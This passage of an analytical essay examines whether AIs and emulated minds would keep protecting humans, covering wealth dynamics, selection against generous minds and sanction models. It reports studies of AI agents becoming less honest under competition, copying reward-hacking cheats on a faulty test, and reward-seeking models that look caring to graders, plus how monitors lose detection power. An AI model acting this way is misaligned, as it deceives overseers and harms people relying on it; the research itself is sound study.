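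The calculation also treats the cost of protection as fixed. That is plausible for medicine and housing if the digital economy can produce them in bulk. But the cost of the heat limit rises with the amount of computing it prevents, and the cost of food could also rise if digital minds wanted the farmland.

### One rich patron

If protection is cheap enough, one generous mind could pay for it even if no other mind contributed. In Hanson's baseline, a mind that owned a thousandth of the economy could fund the protection described above with about one part in 17,000 of its wealth.

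Such patrons might emerge by chance. Leonard Dung's *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* argued that earlier work on how humanity might survive AI had partly neglected futures with many superhuman AIs. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied with a simple model in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). Suppose each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its goals fit with human ones. With only one AI, humans have a 10 per cent chance of survival. With many, about a tenth will be aligned. If the AIs bargain and don't fight, the aligned ones should end up with about a tenth of the resources, and humans survive. Anyone who dislikes risk would prefer a guaranteed tenth of the resources to a 10 per cent chance of all of them.

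Cappelen and colleagues list several ways this could go wrong. The AIs might fight after all. Misaligned AIs might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around. Whatever makes some AIs aligned might make them less capable, which would weaken them in bargaining. They conclude that it is hard to say whether many AIs would be safer for humans than one.

Their model also assumes that each AI turns out aligned or misaligned independently of the others. If most are copies of one AI or were trained similarly, they will tend to be aligned or misaligned together, and a million copies of a misaligned AI would include no patron for humans.

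Mohseni argues that one well-aligned AI is not enough. In a model where AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, an AI that gives some to humans grows more slowly than AIs that give nothing. As long as at least one AI cares too little about humans, the human share eventually falls to or below the level that restores the baseline. If humans need a tenth of all resources and aligned AIs own only a tenth, those AIs would have to give humans everything they own, leaving nothing to invest.

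This disagreement is partly about what protection costs. Mohseni assumes that humans need a fixed share of the economy, so a patron with a shrinking share must eventually fail them. If humans need a fixed amount instead, a patron with a shrinking share can still pay for their protection for a long time.

A very rich mind that cared about humans could feed eight billion people without anyone's permission, but to keep the planet cool it would have to persuade or pay every other mind to produce less heat. Moving everyone indoors might be cheaper. Humans would also depend on that one mind's continued goodwill and solvency, with no reason to expect another to be ready to support them if it failed.

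### Giving as its own reward

Free riding depends on a donor caring only about the result of a gift. In the example with 100 minds, a unit spent on humans brings each mind 0.05, whoever pays for it. If a mind also got 0.96 from the act of giving, it would pay whether or not the others did, since their gifts couldn't give it that satisfaction. People already give to win praise, to escape blame or to live up to their idea of themselves. Forethought's authors doubt that these motives would be enough on a large scale, because social pressure probably works best in communities of hundreds or thousands, and it may reward causes that do little good.

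Minds can also use generosity to advertise wealth. Bostrom discusses displays that only the rich or fit can manage, such as a peacock's tail, and supporting a city of humans would prove that a mind had money to spare. But he thinks advanced minds may have cheaper ways to prove it. Lenders today look at bank statements rather than Rolex watches, and an auditor might be able to inspect a digital mind directly.

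A display doesn't have to help anyone, either. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying huge amounts of their wealth. Digital minds that gave for show might build humans a magnificent concert hall but neglect the sewers.

### What emulations would remember

Emulations would have a more personal reason to give to humans. They would remember being hungry and ill, and many would have living parents or children. But Hanson's account of copying suggests that their loyalty would be spread very unevenly among humans. If the most employable lawyer had a million copies, her two children would have a million digital mothers, while most children would have none.

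Those mothers would earn little more than the cost of their hardware, but together they could still do a lot for one family. At a wage of $2.35 an hour, a million copies who each saved 1 per cent of their pay could send home $23,500 an hour. Supporting the billions of people with no emulated relatives would require kindness towards people outside the family, or generosity from the hardware's owners.

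Ems' memories of their human families may also come to matter less to them. At the speed Hanson expects, an em would live a thousand years for every year its biological family lives. Bostrom warns that values last only if minds stay alive without changing them, or pass them on undiluted to almost all their successors. He suggests that an upload could authorize an earlier copy of itself to reverse changes that the copy would not have approved. An uploaded mother could use this arrangement to preserve her concern for her children, but it would not protect strangers she had never cared about.

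## Could humans be priced out of land and energy?

Humans who couldn't rely on gifts might still live off income from their property, since they would start with nearly all the world's land, buildings and shares. But ordinary buying and selling could leave them without the means to live, even if digital minds never seized anything.

Suppose data centre companies want land in a farming district. One family sells them its fields for ten times what a farmer would pay, and spends most of the money. A neighbour keeps their land but rents it to a solar company for more than they could earn from wheat. Both deals are voluntary and benefit both sides. But the people who ate the wheat had no say in either deal, and the family's grandchildren can't afford to buy the fields back.

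### Living on capital

Suppose humans and digital minds both earn 5 per cent a year on their wealth, but humans spend 3 per cent of theirs each year while digital minds reinvest everything. Human wealth then grows by almost 2 per cent a year, or about sixfold in a century. But the ratio of human to digital wealth falls by 3 per cent a year, so it halves roughly every 23 years. Once the human share of all wealth is small, that share halves at the same pace. The rate of return doesn't affect this relative decline as long as both sides earn the same rate.

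If humans began with 90 per cent of all wealth, their share would fall to 50 per cent after 72 years and 2 per cent after 200. If digital minds earned 8 per cent while humans still earned 5, the human share would fall to 50 per cent in only 12 years.

In the past, accumulating capital lowered its return and raised wages, because extra machines needed workers. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that this check on inequality stops once machines can replace workers. Nearly everything then ends up with whoever starts richest, saves most and takes the right amount of risk. A family that spent its capital could not earn it back. Trammell focuses on rich human dynasties, but he notes that AI agents may find it easier than people to commit to a policy, which would help them keep saving.

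Most digital minds would have little to save if wages were close to the cost of hardware. The saving would have to come from richer minds or from groups that invest for their members, which Hanson told io9 clans of copies might do. If humans kept owning all the capital, digital minds would never become wealthier than humans.

### What would get cheaper, and what dearer?

A shrinking share of wealth does humans no harm if the things they need stay affordable. Lecture slides in JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024) point out that technology cannot make everything relatively cheaper. Computers and robots can multiply in a way that land, energy and raw materials cannot.

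| What humans buy | What limits the supply | Likely price relative to other goods |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes, furniture, appliances | Factories and robots | Falls |
| Medical advice and new drugs | Computing and research, plus any patents | Falls, patents aside |
| A home | Building work and a plot of land | Building falls, the plot rises |
| Food | Farmland, water and energy | Rises, unless new methods save enough land |
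| Electricity and fuel | Sunlight, sites and raw materials | Rises once the good sites are taken |
| Cool land near the sea | Geography | Rises |

The last row matters because computers produce heat. Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of an em city. According to Reason, he guesses that such cities would cluster near the poles and the coasts, perhaps starting in Norway.

Suppose the price of land and energy rises by 5 per cent a year, in line with digital wealth, while the budget of a family living on capital grows by just under 2 per cent a year. If the family starts by spending a tenth of its budget on the land and energy used for its food and home, the same land and energy would take the whole budget after 76 years, even though that budget would be four times as large.

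Trammell thinks natural resources will stay a minor expense for a long time. About 5 per cent of world income now goes to them, and there are few signs that this share will rise. But he presumes that it will approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

The difference is decisive for humans. Let h be their share of all wealth and s the share of world income that goes to natural resources. In the example above, humans spend 3 per cent of their wealth and world income is 5 per cent of all wealth, so human spending is 0.6h of world income. If humans need a third of all natural resources, they can afford them only while

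0.6h ≥ s/3

The last column below assumes that humans start with 90 per cent of all wealth and that s stays fixed.

| Share of world income going to natural resources | Share of wealth humans need | Years until they fall below it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 189 |
| 20% | 11% | 140 |
| 50% | 28% | 104 |
| 100% | 56% | 65 |

Humans could protect themselves by owning the land they need. A family that eats from its own field doesn't need to worry about the field's market price, as long as it never sells and owes no tax on the rising value. Such land is still cheap in some places. Trammell calculates that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The house would be a poor investment, because most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people, neither of which is of much use in an automated economy.

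### When energy is worth more as computing

Noah Smith's case for well-paid human jobs depends on a shortage of computing power, but he makes an exception for energy, which humans and AI both use. If energy were the only thing needed to make more computing power, Smith writes in Noahpinion, it could make economic sense to starve people to get that energy.

A human body uses about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If computing earned $2 per kilowatt-hour, feeding one person would cost at least $4.80 a day in lost computing revenue, more than the $4.28 a healthy diet costs now. The loss would be much larger than this minimum because crops turn only a small part of the sunlight they receive into food.

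Computing already earns more than that. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so at March 2026 rents it brings in more than $3 per kilowatt-hour. Nobody starves as a result, because most of the rent pays for the chip and its building, and another kilowatt-hour is useless without another chip. This is Smith's main reason for doubting that his exception will apply. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be limiting computing. His argument would be weaker if robots learned to build chip factories cheaply.

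Smith also expects governments to limit or tax AI's energy use before people starve. But his own examples show that markets can send local resources to richer buyers far away. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short. Cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s, when India's government answered to London.

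The economist Anton Korinek generalises the problem in the Darden School of Business paper *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. Humans need food and machines need electricity, and as machines take more of the world's scarce resources, most humans could fall below subsistence. Thomas Malthus feared that people would multiply until food ran short, but in Korinek's version the machines multiply, so humans could go hungry even if their own population doesn't grow.

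Phone buyers are already losing a similar but much less serious contest over memory chips. Phones and data centres use the same types of chip, and supply agreements and AI orders now account for about half of available capacity. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports that the research firm IDC expects the average phone price to rise by 28.7 per cent in 2026 and by another 16.5 per cent in 2027. IDC also expects shipments of phones priced below $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. It had previously forecast 285 million for 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026).

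People with less money lose most. IDC expects shipments in 2027 to fall by 2.8 per cent for iPhones and 15.8 per cent for Android phones, although nobody has broken a contract or taken anyone's phone. The firms outbidding phone makers for memory are run by people, not digital minds, and IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028. The supply of farmland can't be expanded in the way that manufacturers can eventually increase the supply of memory by building more factories.

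### Poor rentiers, and people with nothing to rent

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines that most humans might become rentiers, people who live on income from property rather than work. They might "eke out a marginal living on their savings" or on state subsidies. Anti-ageing medicine, virtual reality and other marvels would exist, but most humans might not be able to afford them.

*Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the book, replies that this is possible but not especially likely. Humans with some capital would do well unless they lost much of it to theft or trickery, or their population grew too fast. That is plausible while land is cheap. Bostrom's list of unaffordable goods is also odd, since it includes medicine and virtual reality, which a digital economy could produce in bulk. Unless patents kept those prices up, his rentiers would more likely be able to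 afford excellent medical care but not housing.

Hanson is more optimistic about humans with property. *The Age of Em* describes them as mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement, far from the em cities, on their investments in the em economy. In a review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan objects to the book's description of such people as marginalised. He argues that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets, everyone would call them fabulously wealthy.

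Hanson does not expect the comfort to last. According to Reason, the ems outcompete slower human investors and resources flow to the companies ems control, though humans' remaining holdings may be too small for ems to bother buying. Spending alone would reduce humans' share of wealth slowly. Humans who started with 90 per cent of all wealth would still have 78 per cent after 30 years. But in an economy that doubles every month, slightly lower returns would reduce their share quickly. If human investments took five weeks to double, human wealth would halve relative to em wealth in less than eight months.

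Trammell expects AI to give everyone with the same budget equally good investment advice, which would remove the disadvantage of having a slow human brain. Small investors would still be at a disadvantage because many fast-growing firms are private and accept money only from large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

Many people have nothing to invest. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. Hanson told io9 that humans without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans", and that ems might mostly offer them a chance to become ems. Wealthy human landowners might not help them, since they could earn more by renting to a data centre than to a poor family.

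Wild land is in a similar position, because it survives only where owners choose, or are required by law, to forgo the income it could earn. Hanson thinks its long-run prospects "look poor". Ems would live in a few dense cities, but he expects the economies that follow theirs to fill the Earth within a few decades.

### The price of a little sunlight

If the economy then expanded into space, human needs would become a tiny part of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that the solar system's other resources are no reason to expect, as some people do, that very capable AIs would leave Earth alone. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so AIs that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy if they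 left a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compared this to the same fraction of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which is $77. Arnault doesn't give that amount to strangers just because he would hardly miss it.

Yudkowsky doesn't think trade solves the problem. Arnault might get $77 worth of pleasure from a biscuit, but he won't pay a stranger that much if a shop sells one for less. Similarly, humans can trade their work for sunlight only if AIs can't get more value by using the sunlight themselves. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land may have been worth more to the settlers than the trade.

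Yudkowsky grants that an AI that wanted humans to live could easily spare the resources. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth. That figure leaves out the energy lost in growing food. Still, the share is so small that an AI with only a slight wish to keep humans alive might house them in sealed habitats and use the rest of the light itself.

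The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AIs might care about humans a little. Readers debating *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in the analogy, though he chose the causes. One reader added that an AI willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival will let them die if taking the Earth apart has made food and air expensive. Slight care therefore works best in an AI that sets aside a small part of its budget for humans.

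Owning a small share of all wealth could be enough for humans to keep Earth's sunlight, even if digital minds did not care about them. If humans started with half of all wealth, earned the same return as digital minds and spent 3 per cent of their wealth a year, their share would take about 700 years to fall to 4.5 parts in 10 billion, which is roughly the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Until then, they could afford a claim on that light at the market price. But they would first have to get through the period when the economy was still confined to Earth and their needs were a much larger part of it. They would also need a legal claim to the light. Nobody now owns sunlight before it reaches Earth, so collectors that left the planet in the dark might not violate anyone's property rights.

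## Would competition weed out minds that spend on humans?

A digital mind that spends part of its income on humans has less left for new hardware and new copies of itself. Minds that spend nothing on humans will grow faster, and could end up owning almost everything even if they start out rare. This can happen without any mind changing its values. Human savers fell behind digital minds that reinvested everything, and minds that support humans would fall behind for the same reason.

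### Why selection might favour neglect

Biological evolution changes human values slowly. Incomes have been rising for a few centuries, or only about a dozen generations, and Hanson thinks the world has changed too fast for evolution to keep up. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and few men do. But some people's values already lead to much faster population growth. Women in the Hutterite religious community have averaged about nine children each.

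Copying would speed up evolution among digital minds. A copy can start work at once and has almost exactly the values of its original, so the values that lead to the most copies would spread as fast as factories can build computers. Hanson expected selection to favour whatever gives a line of copies the highest long-term return on its investments, so uploads who copied themselves recklessly would be numerous for a while and then lose out. Leisure would survive if it made workers productive enough to cover its cost.

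Competition would eliminate spending on "frills" that don't pay for themselves. Hanson thought the wish to have children would be among the hardest values to change, but he expected children to be a poor investment because adult copies can do nearly everything a new child would grow up to do. If selection can weaken the wish for children, it should weaken concern for unrelated humans more easily.

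Bostrom applied the argument to any population in which some minds spend resources on things they enjoy and others spend only on growth. In one of his examples, an upload buys arithmetic, language and even decision-making from specialist software. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking would be like hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, and more efficient uploads would outcompete them. Bostrom thought there was no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution would go this way by default.

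In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to hand more and more power to the AIs that perform best. He thinks selfish AIs will often have the advantage.

Selection only works on differences between AIs. In Mohseni's model, if every AI puts the same weight on human welfare, they can all give away the same fraction of their wealth without any of them gaining on the others. An AI that gives away less than the rest would gain on them.

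### How fast would carers fall behind?

Call the minds that spend on humans carers. Suppose a neglectful mind reinvests everything it can and grows at a rate g, while a carer gives humans a fraction x of what it could have reinvested and grows at g(1 − x). If they start out equally rich, then after a time t

neglectful wealth ÷ carer wealth = e^(gxt)

This ratio doubles every time the economy has doubled 1/x times. At 1 per cent, that is once every 100 doublings.

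| Fraction given to humans | Doublings of the economy until carers' relative wealth halves | If the economy doubles monthly | If it doubles every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 months | 150 years |
| 1% | 100 | 8 years | 1,500 years |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 833 years | 150,000 years |

Hanson's baseline for an em economy is doubling every month, while doubling every 15 years is closer to the pace of today's world economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If the wealth of digital minds grew at that intermediate rate, it would double every five and a half months, and carers who gave 1 per cent would lose half their relative wealth in 46 years.

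Even if the carers' share of wealth halved, they would not be eliminated. If carers began with 99 per cent of all wealth and gave away 1 per cent, neglectful minds would need more than 660 doublings to match their wealth. That would take 55 years in Hanson's baseline and almost 10,000 years at the slower pace. Carers would keep getting richer, only slightly more slowly than their rivals.

The economy may not be able to double that many times. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of power, and 44 doublings would raise that to the Sun's entire output. By then, neglectful minds would be only 1.4 times as rich as carers who gave 1 per cent, but 21 times as rich as carers who gave 10 per cent. The value of output can grow faster than energy use, so 44 is not a strict limit. Still, carers who give a little could easily survive a period of explosive growth that more generous carers would not.

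Selection could continue after growth stopped, because hardware wears out. Suppose the number of chips stays constant, each chip lasts five years, and minds buy replacements with whatever they have kept. Carers who gave away 1 per cent would lose 1 per cent of their relative wealth in every round, and half of it after 69 rounds, or about 345 years.

In all these figures, x is a fraction of what a mind could reinvest, which may be far less than its income. An em that earns $2.35 an hour and pays $2.30 for hardware has only five cents to reinvest. If it sends 1 per cent of its wage to its human family, it gives up almost half of those five cents. Its relative wealth then halves after about two doublings of the economy, or two months in Hanson's baseline. So when competition pushes wages down to the cost of hardware, selection against generous workers becomes very fast. The owners of the hardware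 have wider margins and could afford to be generous for much longer.

### If the bill stays the same

A mind that gives 1 per cent forever gives more and more in absolute terms. If humans need only a fixed amount, carers can cut the percentage as they get richer.

Suppose carers start out spending 1 per cent of their investable income on humans and the amount never rises. When their income has doubled, they spend 0.5 per cent of it, and after ten doublings they spend less than 0.001 per cent. The losses shrink so quickly that their total approaches a limit. In the long run carers have 99 per cent of the wealth they would have had if they had given nothing, and selection against them practically stops.

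The result is similar if the bill grows, but more slowly than the economy. If the bill starts at a fraction x and grows at k times the economy's rate, the carers' permanent loss is x/(1 − k).

| Growth in the cost of protecting humans | Carers' permanent loss, if the bill starts at 1% |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Half as fast as the economy | 2% |
| Nine-tenths as fast | 10% |
| As fast as the economy | Everything, eventually |

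Carers would therefore lose little of their share by supplying medicine and clothing. But they could eventually lose almost all of it by sparing farmland or limiting waste heat, if the income they gave up grew with the economy.

Carers can also postpone any spending that isn't urgent. In 2019, Paul Christiano used the name "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that a group with better values and equal resources could copy whatever an AI with bad values might do to gain influence over the long-run future. A carer could reinvest everything now, keep up with its neglectful rivals and be generous later. Carl Shulman made a similar argument about space in 2012. Settlers who want to fill other solar systems with happy lives could spread almost as fast as settlers who only want to spread, because they could claim the territory first and decide later how to use it.

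This fits Hanson's account well. If selection favours the highest long-term return, it works against impatience, and a mind that cares about humans can be as patient as any other.

But humans can't postpone eating. Carers would have to pay for food and safety immediately and delay only the extras. They could afford this if the basics cost little and that cost grew slowly. Carers also can't copy some of the strategies open to neglectful minds. A mind that wants humans to live gains nothing from extra computing that makes the planet too hot for them, even if that computing would be profitable. It also can't credibly threaten to harm humans, while a neglectful mind could use such a threat to extort money from carers.

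A long delay is risky. If rivalry never ends, the first carers to start giving will fall behind, so each has a reason to keep waiting. Their values may also change while they wait. Bostrom notes that if caring minds sometimes turn neglectful, at least as much change must happen in the other direction to compensate. If 1 per cent of the carers' wealth passed to neglectful successors with every doubling of the economy, and none came back, half of it would be gone after 69 doublings. Until a patient carer starts giving, its spending looks the same as that of a mind that will never give anything.

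### Punishing neglect

Neglectful minds lose their advantage if neglect is expensive. Mohseni calls any loss imposed on such a mind a sanction, whether monitors confiscate its hardware, developers retire it or customers leave. Suppose carers give humans a fraction x of their resources. Monitors detect a neglectful mind with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Carers then keep 1 − x and neglectful minds keep 1 − σq on average, so neglectful minds spread if

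σq < x

If carers give humans 10 per cent of their resources and monitors confiscate half the resources of any neglectful mind they catch, monitors must catch more than one in five for neglect to be a disadvantage on average. If humans need only 1 per cent, that threshold falls to one in 50.

The condition becomes harder to meet if the monitors are themselves digital minds from the same population. As neglect spreads, fewer minds are willing to report it. Mohseni assumes that detection falls in proportion, to q₀(1 − z), where z is the neglectful minds' share of the population and q₀ is the chance of detection when nearly everyone is a carer. There is then a tipping point at

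z† = 1 − x/(σq₀)

Suppose carers give 10 per cent, monitors take half the resources of those they catch, and q₀ is 40 per cent. The tipping point is then 1 − 0.1/0.2, or 50 per cent.

| Neglectful share of the population | Chance of detection | Average loss from sanctions | Neglectful minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 18% | Die out |
| 40% | 24% | 12% | Die out |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | Hold steady |
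| 60% | 16% | 8% | Take over |

A population with few neglectful minds can look safe for a long time until a single shock makes it unsafe. If a badly trained new model took over 60 per cent of the market in one year, the sanctions that had worked until then would no longer be enough. If q₀ fell to 20 per cent because neglect became easier to hide, the tipping point would drop to zero, and even a few neglectful minds could take over. If monitors from outside the population always caught 40 per cent, the average loss would stay at 20 per cent and neglectful minds would die out however many there were.

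Mohseni also simulated selection among five types of AI, whose weights on human welfare ranged from 0 to 0.999. At the start, four-fifths of the population had a weight of at least 0.99, and only AIs with weights that high acted as monitors. Capability rose a thousandfold over the simulation, which made neglect harder to detect. If the number of monitors stayed constant, the chance of detection under the formula would fall from about 65 per cent to below 1 per cent.

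With a fixed mix of AIs, average human welfare fell below its pre-AI baseline 75 per cent of the way through this rise in capability. With selection, it fell below the baseline earlier, at 68 per cent when selection was slow, 49 per cent at medium speed and 29 per cent when it was fast. The fall came later if detection didn't get worse as AIs became more capable. Welfare fell below the baseline even without selection in these runs because Mohseni also assumed that AIs were becoming more independent and better at bargaining.

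Both the condition and the tipping point treat x as constant. If the cost of protection stays fixed while the economy grows, x shrinks, and sanctions too weak to stop neglect at first may be enough later.

### Would developers breed caring minds?

Developers choose which AI models to copy, change or retire, much as sheepdog owners breed from dogs that work well with them rather than dogs that bite. Mohseni cites Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who argued in 2025 that this process resembles domestication more than natural selection. If buyers want an AI that treats people well, then treating people well is what gets it copied.

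Mohseni's condition allows for this, because losing customers or a developer's support counts as a sanction. Boudry and Friederich's point is therefore a reason to expect strong sanctions today, and it will remain one as long as humans decide which minds get copied, can recognise the ones that care about humans, and want to choose them.

Breeding can go wrong when the breeder wants something else, as Hanson's lenders show. They would select as deliberately as a dog breeder, but for loan repayment. They would look for the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since those people would be most likely to repay. Lenders could change values faster than blind evolution would. Hanson even suggested that someone might give an upload the equivalent of mood-altering drugs, or torture it, and rerun the experiment from the same starting point until it worked. He didn't recommend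 this, and he suspected that ordinary human values vary enough to make it unnecessary.

Copying is also far more reliable for software than for animals. Bostrom notes that a computer could verify that a copy is identical to the original before running it, and that encryption could ensure that any random change makes a program useless. These checks would stop accidental mutation, but an upload could still change through experience, upgrades or new combinations of mental modules. Bostrom thought that only a completely static society could rule out such changes.

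Even perfect copying doesn't help if some of the originals neglect humans. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would upload, copy themselves many times and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population. AI developers have more control, since they can decide not to release a model. But it would take only one developer to release a neglectful model.

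Humans no longer control the breeding of digital minds once those minds choose their own successors. A clan of copies that decides which of its members to duplicate might select for kindness to humans if it valued that trait, but a rival clan that selected only for profit would grow faster.

### What experiments with AI agents have found

A researcher could test the selection argument directly by giving AI agents money to invest, letting some of them spend part of it on people who can't reward or punish anyone, and recording whose share grows. The experiment would mainly help show whether generous agents stay generous as their rivals pull ahead, since the arithmetic of growth hardly needs testing. None of the studies below is an experiment of this kind, but each tests something the argument depends on.

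In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied whether competition for an audience makes AI less honest. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task they used 1,024 real products, candidates or stories. The model wrote competing messages, and GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different biographies, who said what they thought and picked a favourite.

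One method trained the model to produce more messages like the winners. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then tested the models on another 1,024 examples per task and used GPT-4o to detect false or misleading content. The table gives results for the second method. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading or false messages before training | After training |
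|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harmful content rose in nine of their ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate.

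The abstract pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent. The gain in sales seems to hold for real buyers, since human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

These models became less honest despite instructions to be truthful. Training rewarded them for winning and never penalised a lie, so in Mohseni's terms the sanction was zero. Even so, more than nine in ten messages contained no falsehood that GPT-4o could detect. A pressure this weak might matter after many rounds of training, but El and Zou trained on their data only once.

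Their audience also had some power because it chose the winner, much as real customers who feel cheated can shop elsewhere. Humans who buy nothing from digital minds would have no such influence, so the experiment may underestimate how badly competing minds would treat them. But it may also overestimate this, because lying to customers can win business and minds would gain nothing from harming bystanders unless it saved money.

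Neglect could also spread by imitation, even if neglectful minds grew no faster than the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that tested whether agents learn to cheat from each other. The agents had to solve programming problems with a faulty test that correct code failed. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

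Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could look at a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

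Catching cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled "rejected". Mohseni's condition doesn't account for this copying, because it assumes that a neglectful mind does no further damage once monitors have caught it and taken its resources.

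Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each. In the first round after the cheat, 11 per cent of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. Neglect would spread far more slowly through growth alone. If carers gave away 1 per cent, the economy would have to double about 680 times for neglectful minds to go from one in 256 to 30 per cent of the total.

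But imitation is easier to undo than growth. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 per cent after three rounds. In a smaller team experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82 per cent of agents cheating despite a warning. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If a neglectful mind had already driven its rivals out of business, however, no rivals would be left to warn.

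Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This supports the comparison with breeding, since developers evidently can produce a model that resists bad examples. But Vaid cites an earlier study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so we can't assume that a model that resists in one setting will resist in another.

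Cheating on a faulty test is still very different from neglecting people. Nobody lost anything by it, and the agents weren't competing for money or hardware. The agents also thought passing the test was part of their task, while nobody asks a mind to let humans go hungry. But the experiments do show that agents infer what is allowed from what the system accepts. If the first mind to stop paying for human protection suffered no penalty, others might follow for that reason alone, long before selection by growth had any effect.

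Selection also happens during training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training methods. Such measurements could help developers find out, before releasing a model, whether a training method is making it care less about people.

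Training might favour reward-seeking, which means working out what will score well and doing that. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simplified mathematical model. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task, and each kind has its own good habit, such as checking a patient's allergies before recommending a drug. Training strengthens each habit on only one kind of task, but it strengthens reward-seeking on all 100. Reward-seeking can therefore overtake the habits even if it starts out much rarer than any of them. In the model, more varied training can always offset a lower starting frequency, but the model is too simple to show how often this happens in practice.

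A reward-seeking AI might treat humans very well during training because its graders reward that. Developers who based new models on the best-behaved ones would keep choosing it, and until the rewards changed, they could not tell it apart from a model that cared about people.

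## Would governments still answer to humans?

Humans who live on dividends need courts to uphold their rights as shareholders, and monitors who catch a neglectful mind need someone with the power to confiscate its hardware. Both depend on governments willing to protect people who no longer work. Governments protect people today partly because they need them, and digital minds could end that need.

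### Why states look after people

States rely on their citizens for taxes, labour, soldiers and consent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this reliance may have done more than elections to keep governments acting in their citizens' interests. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people have families and can refuse orders.

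Suppose a government spends $10,000 on a child's schooling, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a 30 per cent tax rate, the government gets back $15,000. If competition from digital minds cuts the gain in earnings to $5,000, the government gets back only $1,500 and loses $8,500 on each child. It would then have a financial reason to close schools, though voters might still insist on them and ministers might still believe in them.

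A government also depends on its soldiers. If it mistreats their families, it risks a coup, or an army that stands aside during an uprising. If digital minds ran the weapons and the surveillance, the government would no longer face that risk, and it could break up protests before they grew.

### How one loss leads to another

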